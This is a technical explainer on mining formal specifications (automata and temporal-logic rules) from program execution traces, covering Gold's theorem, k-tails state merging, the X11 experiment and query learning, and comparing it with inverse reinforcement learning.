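# Specification Mining from Execution Traces and Its Relation to Reward Learning

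## Traces, specifications and reward functions

Specification mining infers a formal rule of correct behaviour from records of what a system did. The system is usually a computer program, the records are logs of its runs, and the rule is something a machine can check, such as a state machine or a logical formula about the order of events. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical statement of a goal, from records of what an agent such as a driver, a robot or an animal did. Both infer a standard for behaviour from observed behaviour, but they come from different disciplines and differ in what the standard looks like and why the behaviour counts as evidence for it.

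### The missing specification

Specification mining began because programmers seldom write the specifications that software verification needs. Testing runs a program on some inputs, whereas verification covers every possible execution. A verifier takes a program and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do, and either establishes that all executions comply or finds one that does not. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus gave an economic reason for the lack of specifications. A rule about the programming language, such as "stay within the bounds of an array", applies to every program in that language, so the effort of stating it once benefits many programs. A rule about the proper use of one program's own data types takes a lot of effort to work out, few people understand the code well enough to do it, and the result may be useful only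 for that program.

In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), Neider and Roy report that researchers still widely regard supplying specifications as a major bottleneck. Writing proofs, the other large task in verification, has become easier. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, ran to about 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, as Donaldson recounts in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Language models now write proofs of this kind with little human effort, and an independent checker rejects any that are wrong. Donaldson points out that the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

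In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attached formal specifications to 500 real issues from software repositories and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolve them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed, which supports the case for verification over testing. Supplying a correct formal specification raised the share of resolved issues from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than with no specification, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The usual fault was that they specified only part of the required behaviour. The model worked from issue descriptions in English, so the results provide little evidence about mining from traces, but they do suggest that good specifications remain valuable and hard to obtain.

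Specification mining assumes that a mostly working program contains evidence of the rules it should follow. Suppose a program opens a file, reads it and closes it, but under one rare condition returns early and leaves the file open. A few ordinary test runs will all show the file being opened, read and closed, so a miner can infer the rule that an opened file must be closed. A verifier that examines every path through the code can then use the rule to find the early return, which no test had triggered. Ammons and colleagues use the example of a server program with this kind of bug in its handling of network connections.

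### Traces, automata and temporal logic

The file program will do as a running example. Record three kinds of event, `open`, `read` and `close`, all concerning the same file. (In a real log the events of many files interleave, and separating them is a job in itself.) A *trace* is the recorded sequence of events from one run, for instance

$$\langle \text{open}, \text{read}, \text{read}, \text{close} \rangle.$$

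A *specification* is a formal rule that every trace either satisfies or violates, so it amounts to a set of allowed traces. For the file, one specification is the set of traces that consist of one `open`, then zero or more reads, then one `close`. This set is infinite. It includes ⟨open, close⟩ and the trace above, but not ⟨open, read⟩, where the file stays open, or ⟨read, open, close⟩, where the read comes before the open.

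A *finite automaton* is a finite description of such an infinite set. It has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states, connected by arrows labeled with event names. The automaton for the file needs three states: *idle*, where it starts, *in use*, and *done*, the only accepting state. An `open` arrow leads from *idle* to *in use*, a `read` arrow from *in use* back to itself, and a `close` arrow from *in use* to *done*. Checking a trace means starting at *idle* and following one arrow per event. The automaton accepts the trace if every event has an arrow to follow and the last arrow ends in an accepting state. It accepts the example trace, which passes through *in use* three times and ends at *done*. It rejects ⟨open, read⟩ because *in use* is not an accepting state, and ⟨read, open, close⟩ because no `read` arrow leaves *idle*.

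*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a second notation, closer to sentences. Its basic units are propositions, each true or false at each position of a trace. Here, the proposition "read" is true at exactly the positions where the event is a `read`. The usual connectives combine propositions (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"), and four temporal operators relate one position to others. LTL originally described infinite traces, but program logs end, so the definitions below are the finite-trace versions from De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Positions count from 0, so the example trace has positions 0 to 3, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

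- **X** φ, "next φ", is true at a position if there is a next position and φ is true there. **X** read is true of the example trace, since the event at position 1 is a `read`. At position 3 it is false, and so is **X** of anything else, because nothing comes next.
- **F** φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ is true now or at some later position. **F** close is true of the example trace and false of ⟨open, read⟩.
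- **G** φ, "always φ", is true if φ is true now and at every later position. **G** read is false of the example trace, which begins with an `open`. **G**(read → **F** close), "always, if there is a read, there is eventually a close", is true: the reads are at positions 1 and 2 and the close is at 3.
- φ **U** ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ is true now or at some later position and φ is true at every position before that one, starting from now. (¬close) **U** read, "no close until a read", is true of the example trace because a read arrives at position 1 and position 0 is not a close. It is false of ⟨open, close⟩. No read ever arrives there, and **U** demands one.

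With these pieces a single formula can capture the whole file rule:

$$\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\big(\text{read}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\text{close} \wedge \neg \mathbf{X}\,\text{true})\big).$$

¬**X** true holds only at the last position, because no position follows it. The formula requires an `open` first, followed by reads until a `close` that ends the trace. It allows exactly the traces the automaton accepts.

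Some LTL formulas mean something different on finite traces than on infinite ones. On an infinite trace, **G F** read, "always eventually read", requires infinitely many reads. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, it requires only that the last event be a `read`, because at the last position "eventually" can only mean "now". The example trace contains two reads but violates the formula because its last event is not a `read`. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, adds thresholds and time limits for quantities such as speed.

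Let $I$ be the set of all possible traces and $C \subseteq I$ the set of correct ones. Ammons and colleagues ask for an automaton that generates exactly $C$, given a collection of unlabelled traces. Neider and Roy start from a set $P$ of desired traces and a set $N$ of undesired ones, and ask for a small formula φ that every trace in $P$ satisfies and every trace in $N$ violates. For example, if $P$ holds ⟨open, close⟩ and ⟨open, read, close⟩ and $N$ holds ⟨open, read⟩, then **F** close is an answer. A formula can be checked directly against $P$ and $N$, but a mined automaton can't be checked against $C$ in the same way, because $C$ is what mining is meant to find.

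Specification mining infers a rule from behaviour and has only indirect access to the intention behind that behaviour. Writing a specification, whether a person or a language model does it, starts from the intention, while verification takes the rule as given and checks the behaviour against it. Model checking, a standard form of verification described in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2025), explores every execution of a finite model of the program and either confirms the rule or returns a trace that breaks it. A mined rule may hold on all the recorded traces but fail on the program's other executions, or it may hold on every execution and still not be what anybody wanted.

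### Rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

In IRL each position of a trace holds a state of the world and the action that the agent took there. A trace from an agent trying to carry out a task is a *demonstration*. The standard setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

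$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\Big|\, s_0\right].$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. The reward here is *Markovian*: it depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but on nothing earlier. A Markovian reward for the file program could pay for closing an open file. It could not pay extra for a close that follows at least one read, unless the state kept a record of the read. (Reward machines, which attach rewards to the arrows of an automaton, lift this restriction.)

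Reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour: the agent acts, collects rewards and works towards an optimal policy. IRL runs the other way. The input is an MDP with the reward removed, plus a set of demonstrations, and the task in Arora and Doshi's definition is to find the reward function that "best explains" the behaviour. For example:

A robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor with cells 1 to 5, walks to cell 4, then to cell 5, and stays there. A reward of 1 for each step spent in cell 5, and 0 elsewhere, explains the path.

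With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight to cell 5 earns $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 8.1$, while delaying by one step earns 7.29, so an optimal agent with this reward would do what the robot did. An agent with a reward for cell 1 would have turned left. The inference depends on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Here, the assumption is that the robot acts optimally. The word "best" also matters, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, including this one.

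*Behaviour cloning*, the most direct form of imitation learning, reproduces an expert's behaviour without inferring a reward, by fitting a policy to the demonstrated pairs of state and action. (Usage varies, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) counts IRL as a branch of imitation learning because it too learns from an expert's demonstrations.) A reward is more useful when the situation changes. If the corridor robot starts in cell 1, a cloned policy has no example to follow, but a reward for cell 5 still implies a walk to the right. Arora and Doshi add that even a change in how reliably actions succeed can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. These advantages depend on IRL having found the right reward.

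### The two problems side by side

| | Specification mining | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Traces of events, sometimes with labels for good and bad | Demonstrations, plus an MDP without its reward |
| Why the data are evidence | Common behaviour is mostly correct, or the labels are | The agent acts optimally, or nearly so |
| Hypothesis class (the candidates a method can return) | Finite automata, LTL formulas, fixed rule templates | Markovian rewards, often weighted sums of features or neural networks |
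| Output | A verdict, "allowed" or "not allowed", for every trace | A number for every state and action |
| Use of the output | Verifying programs, finding bugs, documenting an interface | Training or planning a policy, predicting an agent |

Weighted sums of features have the form $R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$. A person chooses the features $\phi_i$, such as speed or distance to the next car, and the method infers the weights. Arora and Doshi describe an early application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Other researchers used IRL to predict taxi routes rather than to train a driver.

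The table has no row for what the observed system could have done instead. The robot's walk to the right is informative because the MDP also allows it to walk left. IRL methods routinely use such untaken alternatives. A miner with only a log of `open`, `read` and `close` usually has no model of the alternatives, so it has to get its evidence from repetition or labels.

### Origins

The older of the two lines begins with grammar inference, which means learning a formal language from example strings. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on identifying languages in the limit supplied much of the theory, and in 1972 Biermann and Feldman published a method for building finite-state machines from samples of their behaviour. By 1998 Cook and Wolf were extracting such machines from event logs of software development work. The name "specification mining" dates from 2002, when Ammons and colleagues treated the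 search for program rules as a grammar inference problem and applied an existing variant of Biermann and Feldman's method. Their working assumption, as summarized on Bodík's project page, *Specification Mining*, is "Common behavior is correct behavior." Most work on mining LTL formulas dates from roughly the past decade.

IRL has a shorter history, although control theorists had long studied a related problem, inverse optimal control. Stuart Russell raised the idea in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for building capable artificial agents. Their methods, which did not draw on automata, characterise all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. Because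 there are a great many, they used linear programming to pick one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

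## Why correct traces do not determine a specification

Suppose the log of the file program holds three traces, all of them correct:

$$\langle \text{open}, \text{close} \rangle,\quad \langle \text{open}, \text{read}, \text{close} \rangle,\quad \langle \text{open}, \text{read}, \text{read}, \text{close} \rangle.$$

A rule fits this log if it allows all three traces. One trivial fitting rule allows every sequence of events, and another allows only these three traces. The rule a programmer would want (one `open`, any number of reads, one `close`) lies between these extremes, as do infinitely many others. Here are four fitting rules, with traces outside the log that each allows or rejects.

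| Rule | ⟨open, read, read, read, close⟩ | ⟨open, read⟩ | ⟨read, open, close⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The last event is a `close` | allowed | rejected | allowed |
| The file rule | allowed | rejected | rejected |
| Only the three logged traces | rejected | rejected | rejected |

A longer log of correct traces can refute a rule that is too strict, but not one that allows too much. For example, a correct run with three reads would refute the bottom row. The rule "allow everything" fits any log of correct behaviour, so a verifier that used it would never find a bug. In LTL this rule is the formula *true*. Neider and Roy point out that it is also the smallest formula that fits, so a search for the shortest fitting formula returns it.

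### Four statements of the mining problem

Ammons and colleagues stated the mining problem four times, changing it whenever they found that it had no solution. Problem 2.1, the ambitious version from the previous section, is to take unlabelled traces and find an automaton that generates exactly the set $C$ of correct traces. This can be impossible because $C$ may be any set of traces, including one whose members no program could list, let alone an automaton. They therefore required $C$ to be *regular*, meaning that a finite automaton can generate it. They chose this restriction because model checkers need finite-state specifications and algorithms for learning finite automata already existed.

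Whole program traces are often not regular. Ammons and colleagues give the example of a program that builds a linked list of $n$ nodes, calling `malloc` for each one, and then calls `free` on each. Its traces consist of $n$ allocations followed by $n$ releases, and a finite automaton cannot count to an arbitrary $n$. Their solution was to cut each trace into pieces, one per object, and give the object the same standard name in every piece. The linked-list trace then becomes $n$ identical copies of ⟨malloc, free⟩. They call such pieces *interaction scenarios* and limit each to at most $k$ objects. The traces of the file example are scenarios with $k = 1$.

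Problem 2.2 assumes that the correct scenarios form a regular set and asks for an automaton that generates exactly that set. This is still impossible, because the training set can be any set of scenarios. Ammons and colleagues allowed this to accommodate logs that contain bugs, but it means the training set need not have any relation to the correct scenarios. For example, the three file traces would be a valid training set for the rule "never close a file".

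Problem 2.3 removes the bugs from the input, so the miner receives an endless sequence of correct scenarios in which every correct scenario appears at least once. After each scenario, the miner outputs an automaton. From some point on, it must always output the same automaton, and that automaton must generate exactly the correct scenarios. This criterion is *identification in the limit*, from Gold's 1967 paper. It is lenient because the data are infinite and free of errors, early wrong guesses are not penalized, and the miner need not know when it has reached the right answer. Even so, Gold proved that no learner can meet it for the class of regular sets.

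### Gold's theorem

The theorem concerns *languages*, which are sets of strings, or here sets of traces. If a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify all its members in the limit from positive examples. The regular languages are such a class. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a version of the proof that needs only a chain of ever larger languages and one language that contains exactly what they contain together. The file program supplies both. Let $L_n$ be the set of traces with one `open`, at most $n$ reads and one `close`, and let $L_\infty$ allow any number of reads:

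$$L_0 \subset L_1 \subset L_2 \subset \dots \subset L_\infty.$$

For any miner, we can construct a log on which it fails. The log repeats ⟨open, close⟩ until the miner outputs $L_0$, then cycles through the two traces of $L_1$ until the miner outputs $L_1$, then through the three traces of $L_2$, and so on.

If the miner never guesses $L_n$ at some stage $n$, the log cycles through $L_n$ forever. The log is then a complete presentation of $L_n$, which the miner has failed to identify. If the miner eventually guesses $L_n$ at every stage $n$, every trace in $L_\infty$ eventually appears, so the log is a complete presentation of $L_\infty$. But the guesses run through $L_0, L_1, L_2, \dots$ and never settle on one language. In both cases, the class contains a language that this miner cannot identify.

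The argument applies to any function from finite logs to guesses, whatever its memory, computing power or biases. Johnson uses this against philosophers who had suggested that a learner could get around the theorem by preferring simple hypotheses, or by treating a sentence's absence as evidence that it is not in the language. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class nest, not from their complexity. A class with a single language is trivial to learn, however intricate the language, because a learner can always guess that one.

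Dana Angluin described the exact condition for a class of languages to be identifiable from correct traces in 1980. Every language $L$ in the class must have a finite subset $T$ such that no other language in the class both contains $T$ and is a proper subset of $L$. For $L_3$, $T$ can be the set containing only the trace with three reads, because no smaller language in the chain contains that trace. $L_\infty$ has no such subset, because any finite $T$ has some largest number of reads $m$, so $L_m$ contains $T$ and is a proper subset of $L_\infty$. Without $L_\infty$, a miner can identify any language in the chain by always guessing the smallest $L_n$ that contains every trace in the log. Any finite class also meets the condition, so the theorem does not apply to a miner that chooses from a fixed, finite list of rules, provided the true rule is on the list.

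Researchers have also relaxed the criterion of success. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), the learner keeps a short list of guesses and succeeds if the target is on it. Two guesses are enough for the file chain, the smallest $L_n$ that covers the log and $L_\infty$, but someone would still have to choose between them.

Another relaxation is to require only new correct strings. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) recount a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for any countable list of candidate languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only unseen members of the target. But such an algorithm may omit much of the target, and a verifier must give a verdict on every trace.

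Johnson, who writes about how children learn language, thinks Gold's theorem has little practical importance because the failures depend on bizarre sequences of examples that children never meet. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which does not stop calculators from working. Program logs aren't chosen by an adversary either, but they are finite, and Johnson observes that the problem is much worse when the learner must be right after a fixed number of examples. Two overlapping languages are then enough to make the learner fail, since all the examples may come from the overlap. The three file traces are in this position, because all four rules in the table allow them.

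### Probabilities

Problem 2.4, the last of the four, assumes that the scenarios come from a probability distribution. Its target is a *probabilistic finite automaton* $M$, which has a probability on each arrow and so generates each trace with some probability. Correct traces should have high probability and incorrect ones low probability, which gives bugs in the log a place in the theory. The miner has to return an automaton $\hat{M}$ that satisfies

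$$D(P^{M}, P^{\hat{M}}) \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $P^M$ is the distribution that $M$ generates and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The running time must be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states and the number of event types. James Horning had already taken this route two years after Gold's theorem: Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, solved a class of inference problems by assuming a probabilistic structure.

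If we assume probabilities for events, the absence of a behavior from a log can be evidence that the specification forbids it. Suppose that, with no limit on reads, the next event for an open file is a `read` or a `close` with probability ½ each. A run then has more than two reads with probability ⅛. The chance of seeing no such run in 100 is $(7/8)^{100}$, about 1.6 in a million, so a log of 100 runs with at most two reads each would be strong evidence for a limit of two. With only three runs, as in the file example, the chance is $(7/8)^3$, or 67%, so the absence of longer runs is almost no evidence of a limit.

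The calculation also depends on the assumed distribution. If only one run in a million had three reads, 100 runs would almost certainly include none. A result by Kalavasis and colleagues implies that random sampling is not enough without such an assumption. They let the samples come from any distribution that gives every string in the target language a positive probability and all other strings zero. They showed that, for most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a broad class can eventually produce all the unseen strings of the target and nothing else. A learner that had identified the target could do this easily.

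Problem 2.4 also has a computational obstacle. Ammons and colleagues report that no efficient algorithm solves it, citing *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994). The theorem in that paper depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn a *parity function* (which indicates whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones) from random examples when a certain fraction of the answers are wrong.

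Kearns and colleagues built a probabilistic automaton with two parallel tracks, one for an even number of 1s so far in a hidden subset of the bits and one for an odd number. It emits random bits and changes track whenever a bit in the subset is 1. Its last bit indicates the track, with an occasional error, so each output string is a noisy parity example. Anyone who could compute a close approximation of the distribution of these strings could predict the parity. An algorithm that efficiently learned all probabilistic automata would therefore refute the assumption that parity is hard to learn from noisy examples.

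An efficient algorithm exists for some deterministic automata without loops. Ammons and colleagues did not use it because many interesting specifications, including the file rule, contain loops. The algorithm also needs different states to have noticeably different continuations, so learning can be difficult even for a deterministic automaton without loops, such as the two-track automaton. Ammons and colleagues instead used a greedy method that merges similar states. It does not guarantee a good approximation, but in their experience it produced compact specifications.

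### Negative examples

Suppose instead that someone adds the traces ⟨open, read⟩ and ⟨read, open, close⟩ to the log and labels them as wrong. The top two rules in the table each allow at least one of these traces, which eliminates them. The file rule and the three-trace rule remain possible. Enough positive and negative examples eventually eliminate every wrong rule, because each wrong rule allows some incorrect trace or forbids some correct one.

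Gold proved this in the same 1967 paper. According to Johnson, he showed that a learner can identify a class far larger than the regular languages if it receives strings labelled as inside or outside the target. In the method, called *identification by enumeration*, the learner puts all the candidates in a fixed order and always guesses the first one consistent with the data so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target misclassifies some trace, and the learner rejects that candidate when it eventually receives the trace's label. With positive examples alone, the learner could never reject "allow everything", so it would never reach a target that came later in the order.

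A natural order is by number of states, which makes the guess the smallest automaton consistent with the labels. Gold proved in 1978 that finding this automaton is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always find it unless P = NP. His proof, described in *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016), turns a logical satisfiability problem into labelled data, so that a small enough automaton exists exactly when the problem has a solution. A 1993 result shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an automaton whose size is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the smallest.

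The search is easy for five short traces, and two states are enough. We can get a two-state automaton from the one for the file rule by merging *done* into *idle*, so that `close` leads back to the start. The result accepts the three correct traces and rejects the two wrong ones, but it also accepts ⟨open, close, open, close⟩, and the five labels don't determine whether a program may reopen a file.

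Negative examples can also be hard to get. Neider and Roy mention autonomous vehicles and medical devices, where collecting examples of undesired behaviour may be infeasible or may endanger people.

### A preference for small or tight rules

With positive examples alone, preferring small rules leads to "allow everything", and preferring *tight* rules, which allow as little as possible, leads to the three-trace rule. It works better to combine the two preferences by considering only automata that have at most $k$ states and accept the log, then choosing one that is as tight as possible, meaning that none of the others allows only a proper subset of the traces it allows.

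The result for the file log depends on $k$. With one state, that state must accept and must have a loop for each event, so the automaton allows everything. Five states are enough to count the reads, and the tightest automaton allows exactly the three logged traces. Three states are too few to count the reads, so the `read` arrow has to loop and the file rule is a solution. There are also three-state solutions that accept the log and reject a run with three reads but allow oddities such as ⟨open, read, read⟩, and tightness does not rank them against the file rule.

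Neider and Roy describe a version of this idea for LTL that limits the size of the formula. In both cases a person sets the limit, and in the file example that limit determines whether the miner generalizes at all. A preference like this always yields an answer, but it adds no information about the program, and Gold's theorem still applies to miners that use it.

### Questions and annotations

A miner that can query a teacher doesn't have to wait for useful traces to turn up. It could query the three traces in the table's column headings. If the answers were "allowed", "not allowed" and "not allowed", only the file rule of the four would fit. Those answers would not exclude a limit of 1,000 reads, and no finite number of such queries would exclude every possible limit. Query learning therefore adds another kind of query, "Is this automaton correct?" If the automaton is wrong, the teacher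 gives a counterexample.

A teacher who can answer the miner's queries correctly is hard to find. An automatic teacher could easily run the program, but this shows only what the program can do, not what it should do. A program that opens a file, reads it and exits without closing it will usually run without an error, so this teacher would accept ⟨open, read⟩. A programmer could give the right answer, if there were not too many queries.

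Recent theory also uses annotations on the correct strings as a source of information. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues showed that languages far beyond the regular ones can be identified from positive examples if each string comes with a record of the steps of the machine that accepts it. In the file example, such a record would give the state as *in use* after the `open` and after the `read`, and as *done* after the `close`. Because the `read` leaves the state unchanged, another `read` must be possible, so the single trace ⟨open, read, close⟩ refutes the three-trace rule.

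Real logs seldom name the states of the automaton being mined. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) weakens the requirement that traces name these states, proving that a small set of annotation tokens is enough however many states the automaton has.

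## Inferring state machines from program traces

Gold's theorem rules out a miner that always finds the right automaton from correct traces. Practical miners therefore use heuristics to decide when two points in a program's runs are the same state. In the six-stage system that Ammons and colleagues built in 2002, the first four stages prepare the traces, the fifth learns an automaton and the sixth prunes it.

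### From a program run to a short string

Their example is a server that uses *sockets*, the operating system's endpoints for network connections. The server calls `socket` to create one, `bind` and `listen` to prepare it, and `accept` for each incoming connection. It then exchanges data over the connection with `read` and `write`, and ends it with `close`.

The first stage, tracing, replaces each library call with a version that also logs the call's name, arguments and return value. In the example log, `socket` returns 7, the program's number for the new socket, and `bind` and `listen` take 7 as an argument. The first `accept` takes 7 and returns 8, the number of the first connection. A later `accept` returns 10 for the second connection.

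The next stage links calls that share data. An expert lists, once per library, which arguments can change an object's state and which depend on it. For example, `bind` changes the state of a socket, while `read` and `write` only depend on it. The tool then goes through the log once, tracks which call last changed each object, and links that call to every later call that depends on the object. No link connects the reads and writes on connection 8 with those on connection 10, so the miner can separate the two sets of calls even if they interleave.

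The third stage cuts the log into the interaction scenarios described in the previous section. The user picks a *seed* call, here `accept`. For each `accept` in the log, the extractor collects up to $N$ calls that the `accept` depends on, directly or through other calls, and up to $N$ calls that depend on the `accept`. It chooses the nearest ones and adds any missing calls on the chains between them. With $N = 10$, the first `accept` gives a scenario of nine calls: `socket`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `read`, `write`, `read`, `write`, `close`. Short scenarios matter because the learner's running time grows with the cube of its input length.

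Equivalent scenarios can look different, so the fourth stage standardises them. It drops arguments that never carry a link, such as memory addresses, and replaces the remaining values with standard names. Socket 7 becomes `x0` and connection 8 becomes `x1`. In the scenario for the second connection, `x1` stands for 10. The stage also puts calls with no link between them into a fixed order, which turns `read`, `write`, `read`, `write` into `read`, `read`, `write`, `write`. Each scenario is now a string of symbols, and equivalent scenarios have identical strings. But the strings no longer record whether the server read before it wrote, so the miner cannot learn a rule about that.

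### Merging states with k-tails

The fifth stage feeds the strings to an existing learner, a variant of Biermann and Feldman's method, which is known as *k-tails*. We can work k-tails by hand on three runs of the file program:

$$\langle \text{open}, \text{read}, \text{close} \rangle,\quad \langle \text{open}, \text{read}, \text{read}, \text{close} \rangle,\quad \langle \text{open}, \text{read}, \text{read}, \text{read}, \text{close} \rangle.$$

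The algorithm first builds a *prefix tree*, an automaton with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. The tree accepts exactly the logged traces.

| State | Events so far | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | `open` |
| 1 | open | `read` |
| 2 | open, read | `read`, `close` |
| 3 | open, read, read | `read`, `close` |
| 4 | open, read, read, read | `close` |
| 5, 6, 7 | the three complete traces | none |

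It then merges any two states that can generate the same sequences of up to $k$ events, and repeats until no such pair remains. With $k = 1$, only the last column matters. States 5, 6 and 7 merge into one final state, and state 2 merges with state 3, which turns the `read` arrow between them into a loop. State 4 stays separate because no `read` follows it, and no other pair matches.

The resulting automaton has five states and accepts one `open`, then one or more reads, then one `close`. Each run in the log has at most three reads, so the miner has generalised to any larger number. Every run also has at least one `read`, so the automaton rejects ⟨open, close⟩, even though the file rule allows it.

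Two `read` arrows leave the merged state, one back to itself and one to state 4. Such an automaton is *non-deterministic*, and it accepts a trace if at least one choice of arrows leads to the end. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) traces this feature of k-tails to the limited depth of the comparison. (State 4 is harmless here, since any trace that passes through it could have stayed in the loop instead.)

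With $k = 2$ the loop disappears. Two more reads can follow state 2 but only one can follow state 3, so the two states no longer match. Only the final states merge, and the automaton accepts only the three logged traces. Adding a run with four reads would bring the loop back.

A small $k$ can also make k-tails merge too many states. *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces* (2020) gives an example with premium and regular customers of an online service. With $k = 1$, k-tails merges states from the two kinds of trace because the next step looks the same. The resulting model allows a premium customer to pay without any shipment and a regular customer to receive a shipment without paying.

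The algorithm provides no way to choose the right $k$ for a given program. *Efficient Induction of Finite State Automata* (2013) raises the more basic objection that nobody had given a formal argument for merging states on such grounds in this whole family of methods. Most later variants keep the prefix tree and change the test for merging, according to *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021). One of them, SEKT, also requires the program's variables to satisfy the same conditions in both states. If the log includes traces labelled as wrong, they can be used to test merges. The RPNI algorithm, described in Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (2018), tries merges one after another and undoes any that would make the automaton accept a wrong trace.

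The learner in the 2002 miner relaxes the test by comparing how likely two states are to generate the same short strings, so a few odd traces among thousands need not stop it from merging two states. It outputs a probabilistic automaton in which the weight of each edge, or arrow, is the number of times the training strings used it.

### Removing rare edges

The user sets $N$ high enough to capture all the interesting calls, so the scenarios usually have irrelevant calls at their ends. In the learned automaton, these show up as many rarely used edges around a busy core. The last stage, the *corer*, removes them. (Whether rare behaviour deserves removal is a question for a later section.)

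Deleting the edges with low weights can remove required events. Suppose that five runs of the file program each read the file 2,000 times. The `read` loop then has a weight of 10,000, while `open` and `close`, the two events that every run must contain, have a weight of 5 each and would be deleted. Ammons and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unlabelled automaton that has the same weights.

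The corer instead calculates how likely a trace is to use an edge at least once. This probability is 1 for `open` and `close`, and 10,000/10,005, or 99.95%, for `read`. In a larger automaton, the calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per edge. The corer deletes edges whose probability is below a cutoff, along with any states that become unreachable, and discards the weights. The result is an ordinary automaton that a person can inspect and a verifier can use.

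### The X11 experiment

Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix computers. They chose the mechanism behind cut and paste because the X11 manual gives rules for it in English, which they could compare with the mined result. One rule is that a program claiming ownership of the current selection must pass along the timestamp of the event, such as a mouse click, that led to the claim.

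The study lists 17 programs, and the results cover 16. One of the researchers ran each program for a few minutes, cutting and pasting and trying out other functions. When the researchers trained the miner on all the traces together, it failed to find the rule because several programs violated the rule. They needed a clean training set and used the miner to help build one.

They put the programs in random order and mined a specification from the first trace alone, which an expert checked for obvious mistakes. They then checked each later trace automatically against the current specification. If the trace passed, they added it to the training set and ran the miner again. If it failed, the expert looked at the scenarios that failed and decided whether the program had broken the rule or the specification was too narrow. The expert also pruned the automaton by hand, because the training set was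 too small for the corer.

Four traces passed automatically, and six failed only because the specification was still too narrow. The other five programs broke the rule in the manual. Two of these had real bugs, and the other three were benign because they used the selection mechanism for private communication, a case the manual should have excluded. Most of the false alarms came early. Five of the first six traces added to the training set after the initial one had failed the check, compared with one of the next four.

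The final machine has six states and nine edges and closely matches the English rule. It also includes the programs' common practice of repeating the claim until a second call confirms that it worked.

To test the corer, Ammons and colleagues compared its scores with the expert's choices on the final automaton before pruning. The expert, who had not seen the scores, kept 12 of the 27 states. The corer and the expert disagreed on five states, or 19%. No cutoff would have matched all the expert's choices, because the expert kept a state with a likelihood of 5% and discarded one with 20%.

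The bugs are good evidence that a mined rule can be useful, but the evidence for automatic mining is weaker. An expert vetted the first specification, judged every failure and did the pruning, and still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces.

### Learning by asking questions

k-tails has to make do with the traces in the log. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, presented an algorithm called L\* that picks the traces it wants to know about. It needs a teacher who can answer the two kinds of query from the previous section, called *membership queries* (about a single trace) and *equivalence queries* (about a whole automaton).

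L\* stores the answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a beginning of a trace and each column for an ending. Each cell contains 1 if the beginning followed by the ending is a correct trace, and 0 otherwise. If two rows differ in any column, their beginnings must lead to different states. When every one-event extension of a known state has the same row as some known state, the table is *closed*, and L\* can construct an automaton from it.

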